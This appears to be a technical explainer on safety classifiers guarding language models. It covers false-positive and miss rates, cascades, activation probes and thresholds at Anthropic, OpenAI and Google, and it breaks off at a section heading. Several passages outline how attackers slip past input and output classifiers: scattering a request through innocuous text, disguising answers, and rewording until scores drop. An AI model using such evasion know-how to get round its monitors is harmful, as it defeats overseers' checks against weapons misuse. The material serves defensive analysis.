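# Classifier guardrails around language models: over-blocking, dialect bias and robustness to rewording

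## Classifiers around a language model and the errors they make

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to decline dangerous requests. Many also add a guardrail, a separate system that checks and can block what users send or what the model writes back. Most guardrails are classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". Developers can use some of them as web services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, also run their own classifiers around their strongest models, mainly to keep people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

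Classifiers let some harmful texts through and block some harmless ones. Because harmless users far outnumber dangerous ones, even a low rate of wrong blocks affects many people.

### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the drug as an example of a medicine that began with a poison. Researchers isolated venom components that make human blood pressure crash. The question is ordinary coursework, but it is closely related to toxicology.

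An input classifier first reads only the user's request and scores how dangerous it looks. If the score is too high, the model never receives the request. Otherwise the request goes to the model, whose own training may lead it to refuse, answer in general terms or answer in full. An output classifier then reads the response, often while the model is still writing, so that it can cut the text off partway. If neither classifier blocks the exchange, the user gets the full response.

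Deployed systems vary this plan. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an older Anthropic design with an input and an output classifier, and a newer one in which a single exchange classifier does both jobs. The exchange classifier scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer together with the request, a batch of word fragments at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different method, used in some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. A suspicious pattern in the model's internal activity pauses the text being sent to the user, and a separate check decides whether the answer resumes or ends. Both companies limit computation by running less demanding checks on everything and more demanding ones only on what looks suspicious.

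A system can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. For example, when the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 5, which has less biological skill, and the user gets Opus 5's answer. Checks can also continue after the user receives an answer. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach set risk levels, sometimes by hand, and may apply stricter blocking to them or ban them.

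### Why a model that refuses still gets a second check

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block, can defeat refusal training. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against a Claude model with only its built-in training, and 4.4 percent of the time when the company added its first generation of classifiers. OpenAI's tests of models without classifiers show how badly refusal training can fail when someone looks for gaps in it. On a set of adversarial biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent and its successor Astra refused 97.3 percent. OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat older models, so the low figure doesn't reflect performance in ordinary use. But even Astra, which had much more training against such attacks, failed to refuse about one in twelve of the cybersecurity prompts.

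A second layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. If a model misses one harmful request in ten and a classifier also misses one in ten, the pair misses one in a hundred, provided the misses are unrelated. If both miss the same requests, the classifier adds nothing. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Separate training does not guarantee that the failures are unrelated, so the overlap has to be measured.

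Classifiers are also easier to change than the model they guard. When testers find a new jailbreak, Anthropic can generate synthetic examples that resemble it and train a new classifier on them. A provider can give different customers different rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards, the looser set for vetted security and life-science professionals.

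Anthropic's first classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. Classifiers are also less flexible than language models. In *TWGuard*, a study of guardrails for Taiwanese users, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) point out that a model can answer a sensitive question with a neutral account of several views, while a guardrail can usually only allow or block.

### General guard models and laboratories' own classifiers

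Some classifiers cover a long list of harms, from hate speech and sexual content to self-harm and violent crime. The best known of these are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers can download and run them themselves. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, PolyGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Chu and colleagues report that ShieldGemma was trained mainly in English, while Llama Guard supports eight languages and PolyGuard seventeen. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for doubtful cases, so that the operator can decide what to do with them. Some guard models are small enough to fit on a cheap graphics card, including the version of Llama Guard on which Chu and colleagues built their own.

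The laboratories' in-house classifiers look for a few severe harms and ignore most others. For each domain, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules for what to allow and what to block, then trains the classifier on examples that a model generates from those rules. Under one such rule, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty controls most tightly. The rules for cyberattacks, which Anthropic published in July 2026, leave out fraud without malware, cheating in games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though other classifiers cover some of these. OpenAI's monitor for Astra first runs a quick check of whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of specific threats.

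The broader the category a classifier is meant to detect, the more often examples of it will appear. Chu and colleagues assembled 18,134 prompts and set the unsafe share at 7.18 percent to match an earlier study of real conversations. They had a model write nearly half of the unsafe prompts. In the logs of one Taiwanese assistant, automatic screening picked 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts for human review, and the reviewers judged 48 unsafe. That is about 0.2 percent of all the prompts, if the screening missed few unsafe ones. Serious attempts to build a weapon must be far rarer than unsafe prompts in general.

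### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A typical classifier gives each text a numerical score and flags the text if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025), a study from a company that sells guardrails, expresses the two errors as conditional probabilities. The false positive rate is the probability that the guardrail rejects a text, given that the text is safe. The miss rate is the probability that it accepts a text, given that the text is harmful.

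The false positive rate is calculated over harmless cases only, and the miss rate over harmful cases only. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both in an outside test of Astra with its safeguards switched on. It sent the system requests that it had already sorted into those a safe system should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the harmful requests and answered 95.3 percent of the benign ones, so its miss rate was 17.1 percent and its false positive rate was 4.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had a miss rate of 33.8 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Astra, the newer system, missed about half as many harmful requests but wrongly refused nearly five times as many benign ones. These rates describe the whole system rather than the classifier alone, because the test also counted answers in which the model avoided the substance of the question.

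Two further measures depend on the traffic as well as on the classifier. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. Precision is the share of flags that are right. If b is the share of traffic that is harmful, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

flag rate = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

precision = b(1 − m) / flag rate

Precision therefore falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the classifier stays exactly the same.

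### What happens when harm is rare

If 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though both rates sound good. If the developers cut the false positive rate to 0.05 percent and the classifier still catches as many harmful exchanges, the wrong flags drop to about 500, and roughly one flag in six is correct.

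The same classifier looks much better on a test set where harm is common. The last row below uses Chu and colleagues' figure of 7.18 percent.

| Harmful exchanges per million | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 71,800 | 1% | 68,210 | about 9,280 | 88% |

With 100 harmful exchanges in a million, correct flags would equal false ones only if the false positive rate were near 0.01 percent, or one in about 10,500 harmless exchanges. The example understates the classifier's difficulty because it treats the harmful exchanges as a fixed set, while a real attacker who is blocked can try again in other words.

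Providers usually publish flag rates, which readers easily mistake for false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025 into January 2026, as a trial alongside the live service. They report a flag rate of 0.05 percent, defined as the proportion of queries refused. In its announcement of the same work, Anthropic gives 0.05 percent as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Converting a flag rate into a false positive rate requires someone to read the flagged queries and decide which were harmless.

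When harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the flag rate, because wrong flags are only a part of all flags. A flag rate of 0.05 percent means 500 flags per million queries. If 95 of those flags are right, the false positive rate is about 0.04 percent, and if 400 are right, it is about 0.01 percent.

The flag rate for a particular group of users can still differ greatly from the average over all traffic. If 1 percent of queries concern biology and all the flags fall on those, an overall flag rate of 0.05 percent means that the system stops one biology query in twenty. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared classifiers that each flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The linear probe, which uses very little compute to classify the guarded model's internal activity, flagged more benign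 scientific requests than the other classifiers.

Flag rates from different times and systems are also hard to compare. Anthropic announced an 87 percent improvement over its first classifiers, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues list a system of the older design in their comparison that refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the drop from that baseline is about a third.

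### Misread policies and wide policies

A classifier may block a harmless request because it misapplies its policy, the written rules for what to block, or because the provider deliberately made the policy broad enough to cover harmless requests. One way to tell which happened is to have a careful person check the request against the rules. If the rules allow coursework on the history of drugs, and the classifier blocks a student's question on that subject because it mentions venom, the classifier has made an error. If the rules block nearly everything in biology, as Anthropic's did when Fable 5 came out, the student's question is still blocked, but the block is what the provider intended.

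Classifiers tend to misread harmless text when it shares vocabulary with harmful text. Kumar and colleagues call such cases pseudo-harm and give medical and legal discussions as examples. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warns that its safeguards may occasionally stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity, which would be a mistake rather than intended policy.

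Penetration testing is an example of legitimate work that a wide policy blocks. Security firms break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. Anthropic classes this as high-risk dual use, meaning that the same activity serves defenders and attackers, and set Fable 5's classifiers to block it. Testers differ from attackers in who they are and what authority they have, and the company intends to keep the block until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. By the company's own rules, blocking a tester with a signed contract is therefore not a false positive, though blocking a request to debug ordinary code would be. Low-risk work such as scanning public systems falls between these cases. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin, which means blocking some requests that are probably harmless to be surer of catching harmful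 ones.

OpenAI's figures suggest that policy can account for much of the blocking. Under standard settings, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a given flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, the settings for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. Better classifiers would have done little for those defenders, because the standard rules were meant to stop such work.

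How much a guardrail should block depends partly on the model behind it. Chu and colleagues told their annotators to mark for blocking only prompts with clear safety risks, and to leave merely sensitive ones for the model to handle. For Astra, OpenAI instead uses its monitor to restrict some dual-use help that the model's refusal training would permit. Developers who download a guard model also adopt its maker's policy, which may not suit them. Chu and colleagues note that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, though both use Mandarin.

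Better training examples or a more capable classifier can reduce misreadings, but when the policy itself is broad, developers have to either redraw the rules or exempt vetted users. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to describe benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier on them. Fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85 percent in its tests, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the clearer policy from that of the more accurate classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

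Anthropic uses "false positive" both for classifier mistakes and for blocks that its own rules required, which makes its progress reports hard to interpret. In one announcement, it says that the safeguards of Fable 5.1 produce 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities with the model. The earlier rules prohibited those searches, so blocking them was not a classifier mistake. Later in the announcement, Anthropic describes the 60 percent as a fall in interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, a measure that includes correct interventions as well as mistaken ones.

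## How input, output and exchange classifiers are layered

Providers usually run several classifiers, and how they are connected determines how their errors combine. If each classifier can block an exchange on its own, every added classifier produces more wrong blocks. In a cascade, when a classifier that needs little compute flags an exchange, a second one that needs more compute decides whether to block it. This reduces wrong blocks, but the second classifier can also clear harmful exchanges that the first one flagged.

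### Layers that can each block

Suppose that any layer may block. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the layers' false positive rates, and m₁, m₂ and so on their miss rates. A harmless exchange gets through only if every layer passes it, and a harmful exchange gets through only if every layer misses it. If the layers make their errors independently, the rates for the whole system are

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

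combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Two layers that each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless exchanges and miss 20 percent of harmful ones would together miss 4 percent of harmful exchanges (0.2 × 0.2) and wrongly block 1.99 percent of harmless ones (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). Adding the second layer removes four fifths of the misses and nearly doubles the wrong blocks.

If both layers instead miss exactly the same harmful exchanges, the pair still misses 20 percent of them. Its false positive rate can rise to 1.99 percent, so all the additional blocks affect harmless users.

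Misses tend to overlap because some requests are hard for any classifier. Suppose half of all harmful requests are plain and half are disguised, and each layer catches every plain request but misses 40 percent of the disguised ones. Each layer then misses 20 percent of harmful requests overall. Even if the layers err independently on the disguised requests, together they miss 16 percent of those, or 8 percent of all harmful requests. That is twice the 4 percent obtained by multiplying the layers' overall miss rates.

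Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest that the overlap between input and output checks can be large. On a set of difficult cybersecurity cases, OpenAI's monitor caught 74.9 percent on prompts, 79.8 percent on the model's answers and 80.6 percent overall. OpenAI does not explain how it combined the results, but the overall figure cannot be an average because it is higher than both of the others. If a case counts as caught when either check flags it, the overall figure would be 94.9 percent if the two checks' errors were independent. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7 percent on prompts, 89.7 percent on answers and 94.8 percent overall. Under the same assumptions, the overall figure would be 98.7 percent.

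SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which one layer made up for a serious weakness in another. An early variant of the model with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, but every variant with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

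The same multiplication applies when a guardrail checks one task many times. This especially affects AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. If a guardrail wrongly stops 0.05 percent of steps and its errors are independent, a 200-step task has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrong stop. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate long-running agent tasks.

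The same calculation applies to an attacker who needs many answers. If they need ten, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of getting past the classifiers, they would get all ten about once in ten million attempts. But if one disguise works every time, needing ten answers adds no protection. OpenAI therefore concentrates its cybersecurity defences on universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. It reasons that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every turn would face exponentially rising effort.

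### When a flag only triggers a second look

A two-stage cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. With independent errors, the formulas change places:

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

combined miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

The two layers from the earlier example would now wrongly block 0.01 percent of harmless exchanges, but they would miss 36 percent of harmful ones. Developers avoid this high miss rate by setting a low threshold for the first stage. That stage then flags far too many exchanges, but this matters less because its flag does not block an exchange by itself.

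Suppose the first stage flags 10 percent of harmless exchanges and misses 1 percent of harmful ones. The cascade then misses 20.8 percent of harmful exchanges, barely more than the second stage would miss alone. The cascade's false positive rate cannot exceed the second stage's 1 percent, however much the two stages' errors overlap.

| Arrangement | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
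| One layer alone | 1% | 20% |
| Either of two layers may block, independent errors | 1.99% | 4% |
| Either may block, both miss the same cases | 1.99% | 20% |
| Cascade of the same two layers, independent errors | 0.01% | 36% |
| Cascade with a low first threshold, independent errors | 0.1% | 20.8% |

A cascade of this kind catches no more than its second stage would catch alone, so its main attraction is price. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a share e of the traffic, then

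average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Anthropic's classifiers moved from the first arrangement to the second between 2025 and January 2026.

### Gaps between an input and an output classifier

Anthropic's 2025 system, Constitutional Classifiers, had an input classifier and an output classifier. Its refusal rate of 0.38 percent and the computation it required made it hard to deploy widely. Cunningham and colleagues later tested their own implementation of the design. They trained the input classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and used an even smaller model to classify the answer as it was generated.

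Attackers found two general ways around the input and output classifiers. Some broke a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through innocuous material, so that the input classifier detected no harmful passage. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who had read the request could understand it. Such disguises also tended to make the answers worse, though by very different amounts.

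In both cases, the system could fail even if a classifier reasonably classified the text it was given, because the harm became clear only from reading the request and the answer together. Stricter thresholds would have done little about this, and would have blocked more harmless text that looked similar.

### The exchange classifier and the price of rereading

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This helps against scattered requests because the model often has to reassemble the pieces when it answers. It helps against disguised answers because the request usually shows how to decode them. Their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the answer too, so they did not need to train a new one.

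Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query as in the older design. Compute use rose by 50 percent because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller one that had checked the answers. An exchange classifier can also work alongside an output classifier, but the researchers left the output classifier out for simplicity.

Reading everything in context can become expensive in long conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) models a monitor's cost as the tokens (word fragments) it reads and those it writes, each multiplied by a price. Reading each message once makes the reading cost proportional to the conversation's length. If the monitor instead rereads the whole conversation at each new message, that cost grows roughly with the square of the number of messages.

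For example, a conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message reads 105,000 tokens in total. Doubling the conversation to 40 messages almost quadruples that total, to 410,000 tokens.

Caching avoids much of this computation by storing the classifier's calculations for text it has already processed, so each new check mainly has to process the new text. Cunningham and colleagues credit caching with making it practical to check an answer repeatedly as the model writes it.

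### Anthropic's two-stage cascade

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. They trained the larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used an internal model about a third of that size for the smaller one. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

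The cost formula reproduces their published breakdown. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the smaller costs about 0.33, and the average is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or 77 percent, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The formula fits their total saving less well. It predicts that the cascade should cost 2.3 times less than running the larger classifier on everything. The researchers report that the new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, and that the updated larger classifier alone would have cost 3 times less, so the cascade accounts for a factor of only 1.8. Rounded inputs or fixed running costs could explain the difference. Either way, the newer classifier and its more efficient software saved more than the cascade did.

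Because the first stage accounted for 77 percent of the cost, even a free second stage would have reduced the total by less than a quarter. To save much more, Anthropic needed a far cheaper way to screen all the traffic.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses these numbers to choose the next token, and a linear probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already processed the text.

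At token t, the probe takes the activations ψ(t), multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results together and adds a constant b:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

The result z(t), called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50 percent, 4 means about 98 percent and −4 about 2 percent. Anthropic's best probe used activations from all the network's layers, and versions that used fewer layers did worse.

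A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of M tokens during training:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Without smoothing, a single high score could block a harmless answer, while too much smoothing weakened detection. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average, so it stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

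### Training the probe to leave harmless beginnings alone

The training data have one label for each whole exchange, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. But the probe has to give a score at every token, before the answer is complete. Two answers about snake venom might share an opening paragraph before one turns into coursework and the other into dangerous instructions, so the same opening is labeled harmless in one exchange and harmful in the other.

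A standard training loss would treat these as equally important examples and push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the shared opening. A probe like that would be of little use for live blocking, since it would view ordinary introductions with suspicion. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

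loss = sum over t of w(t) × BCE(y, σ(z̄(t)))

w(t) = exp(z̄(t) / τ) / sum over s of exp(z̄(s) / τ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when the predicted probability is close to the label and large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The weights w(t) add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are on the highest-scoring tokens.

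Suppose an exchange has only three scored positions, with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 4. If the exchange is harmful and the harm comes at the end, the probe has scored it correctly. A plain average of the three losses would still be 2.7, because the low scores at the start each add a large loss. The weighted loss is about 0.02, because the last position receives nearly all the weight.

If the same scores come from a harmless exchange, the high final score is a false alarm. The plain average is now 1.4, while the weighted loss is 4.0. The higher weighted loss better reflects the effect on the user, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt an answer, however well the probe scored the rest. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because it would also give heavy weight to the confident "harmless" scores at the start of a harmful exchange and penalize them.

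In the researchers' tests, smoothing and weighting both improved detection at a fixed refusal rate, and using them together worked best. The probe also needs very little compute. They estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

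### Why the probe and the external classifier make different errors

An external classifier uses only the text, while the probe uses the guarded model's activations as it interprets the request and writes the answer. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its activations may contain evidence that another model would not find in the text. Anthropic also argues that a model's activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output.

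Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked attack attempts from most to least suspicious. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' rankings matched each other, even though the researchers had trained all of them on the same kind of data. This suggests that the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier rely on partly different evidence.

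Two classifiers with similar rankings may still miss different attacks, so combining them gives more direct evidence. The researchers averaged the logits of pairs of classifiers and set every pair to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. The probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let fewer attacks through than the two external classifiers together, although the external pair used more compute. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which would inflate the results somewhat. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku, so this probably had little effect on that pair's result.

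### The production system of January 2026

Anthropic's production design uses the probe twice. The probe screens every exchange, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision depends on a weighted sum of both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a student's toxicology question a logit of 2, and the classifier gives it −4 because it resembles ordinary coursework. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8, or −0.7, so with a blocking threshold of 0, the student would get an answer. A high probe logit can also outweigh a weakly negative classifier logit. Logits of 4 and −2 give a final score of 1.3, which is above the threshold.

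In the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The system refused 0.05 percent of queries, so fewer than 1 percent of the probe's flags led to a refusal. If the probe had blocked queries on its own at that threshold, it would have refused about one in 18.

Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average of about 0.055 times the external classifier's compute, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is a reduction by a factor of 7.9, close to the factor of roughly 8 that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also compared the compute used by all four designs, setting the input and output pair at 100.

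| System | Classifiers | Relative compute | Refusals, share of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for requests and answers | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

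If the older design added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, 3.5 percent of that increase is about 0.8 percent of the model's compute. Anthropic gives a similar figure, about 1 percent, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The production system uses by far the least compute, and testers found the fewest serious vulnerabilities per query in it. But it refused 500 queries per million, compared with 360 for the two-stage cascade. The comparison is imprecise because the systems guarded different Claude models and so received different traffic.

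The probe tends to flag benign scientific requests, which may partly explain the increase. The external classifier can correct many of these errors, but the probe still has more than half the weight in the final score. Cunningham and colleagues do not report separate production refusal rates for scientists, so the effect on them is unknown.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's monitor for Astra is also a cascade, but its first stage looks for sensitive subjects. This stage runs several fast classifiers and escalates the content if any of them flags it. Some are updated versions of classifiers that OpenAI used with earlier models, while others read Astra's activations. Letting any classifier escalate content reduces misses, and the extra false flags use computing time but don't directly block anyone.

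OpenAI trained the second stage, a language model it calls a safety reasoner, to reason about whether content breaks the company's rules. The monitor restricts dual-use help such as troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses, unless the user belongs to a programme for vetted researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which targets attempts to get around safeguards. A biology student's homework should pass Anthropic's first stage but trigger OpenAI's, because it is about biology. A topic filter therefore sends more traffic to the reasoner when more of that traffic concerns the topic, and in a service for biologists it would send almost everything. However, judging the subject of a text is simpler than judging whether it is dangerous, so a small classifier may do it reliably. The filter would be most vulnerable to requests that hide their subject.

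In July 2026, OpenAI added checks to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that pause an answer when the model's activations look suspicious, but did not add them to Luna, the family's cheapest model. OpenAI says activation patterns differ between models, so it must retrain and retune these classifiers for each one. An external text classifier avoids this work because a company can use the same one with several models.

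Astra also has a monitor for agents that act outside their user's instructions. It reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. Because it can intervene independently of the misuse monitor, its false alarms add to the total, as in the formula for layers that can each block. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks that developers run through OpenAI's API stop.

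### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these read only the user's input, and the researchers leave the model's answers to future work. Google has since used this work to guide the probes it deployed in Gemini products.

In one study, probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary computer code, and some included one harmful request. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99.1 percent of these attacks, because the harmless code lowered the average. One probe that instead used the highest score anywhere in the prompt missed none of the attacks but flagged 82.1 percent of the harmless long prompts.

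The probe the researchers selected averages the scores within ten-token windows, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and then takes the highest average. It missed 3.0 percent of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of the long harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

How a probe is trained also matters. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with plain averages, then applied an exponential moving average, which Anthropic also uses. The probe wrongly flagged 75.4 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's smoothing and weighted loss are meant to prevent such false alarms, but Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe trained that way.

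Google's cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is at or below the lower one, the request passes. If it is at or above the upper one, the system flags the request without consulting another model. Only requests that score between the two go to a larger language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the larger model checks everything the probe marks as suspicious.

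Kramár and colleagues report that such a cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They also describe a cascade that sends 8 percent of requests to Flash and does better than either the probe or Flash alone. By the cost formula, if all requests were equally long, sending 8 percent of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all. The one-fiftieth figure must come from a setting that uses Flash less often, or from escalated requests that are shorter than average. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain.

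Flash, the larger model, was more accurate than the selected probe on some inputs and less accurate on others, and beyond a certain point, sending it more requests increased the error. It wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of short, harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a past breach, compared with 6.7 percent for the probe. It did better against newly disguised attacks, missing 20.7 percent compared with the probe's 42.5 percent. A second opinion from Flash could therefore be worse than the probe's verdict for a student asking harmless security questions. Anthropic's external classifiers, by contrast, flagged fewer harmless scientific questions.

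## Choosing how much to block

A provider should set a classifier's threshold according to how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one. Decision theory turns that comparison into a simple rule. The best-documented practical case is how Anthropic handled Claude Fable 5 and its successors between June and December 2026.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

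p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_block + C_miss) > C_block, so the rule is

block when p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a provider judges one miss to be 999 times as bad as one wrong block. The system should then block any request whose chance of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1 percent, even if the request is 99.8 percent likely to be harmless. Among requests exactly at this threshold, the system blocks 999 harmless ones for each harmful one, and those 999 wrong blocks are together as bad as the one miss they prevent.

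A filter can therefore be worth running even if nearly all its flags are wrong. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, a classifier produced 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. If a wrong block does one unit of harm and a miss does 999, the correct flags prevent about 95,000 units of harm and the wrong ones cause about 10,000. If a miss does only 50 units, the correct flags prevent 4,750 and the filter does more harm than good.

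The rule also means that one threshold cannot suit every kind of content. Letting a chatbot make a rude remark may do about as much damage as blocking a harmless one, which puts the threshold for rudeness at 50 percent. At that threshold, a request with a 40 percent chance of helping someone make a nerve agent would get through, but the lower threshold needed for weapons would block almost any heated conversation if it were also used for rudeness.

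Any threshold also implies a relative weighting of misses and wrong blocks. A provider that blocks at probability t is treating one miss as equal to (1 − t) / t wrong blocks, which is 99 wrong blocks for a threshold of 1 percent. Few providers publish this figure.

### When the rule holds

The rule requires calibrated scores, which means, for example, that one in a thousand requests with a score of 0.1 percent is harmful. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated because developers usually train classifiers on a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only one real request in 10,000 is. Even if the examples otherwise resemble real requests, the raw score overstates the odds of harm by a factor of 9,999. A request with a 0.1 percent probability of being harmful then gets a raw score of about 91 percent.

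Developers can choose a threshold that gives an acceptable flag rate on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. This limits the number of wrong blocks in advance, but it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the classifiers will miss.

Setting the threshold also requires rough estimates of the harm from a wrong block (C_block) and from a miss (C_miss). When misses are much more harmful than wrong blocks, the threshold is close to C_block / C_miss, so a tenfold error in the estimated harm of a miss shifts the threshold about tenfold. For biological weapons, that estimate combines a very small chance of an attack with an enormous loss, and careful people could disagree about it by much more than a factor of ten. A miss also adds little danger if an attacker can get the same answer from a weaker model.

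Finally, the derivation assumes that users do not respond to the filter. Attackers reword blocked requests until the score drops, so the requests just below the threshold become more dangerous than their scores indicate. Harmless users respond too, by rephrasing, giving up or moving to another service.

### A new threshold or a better classifier

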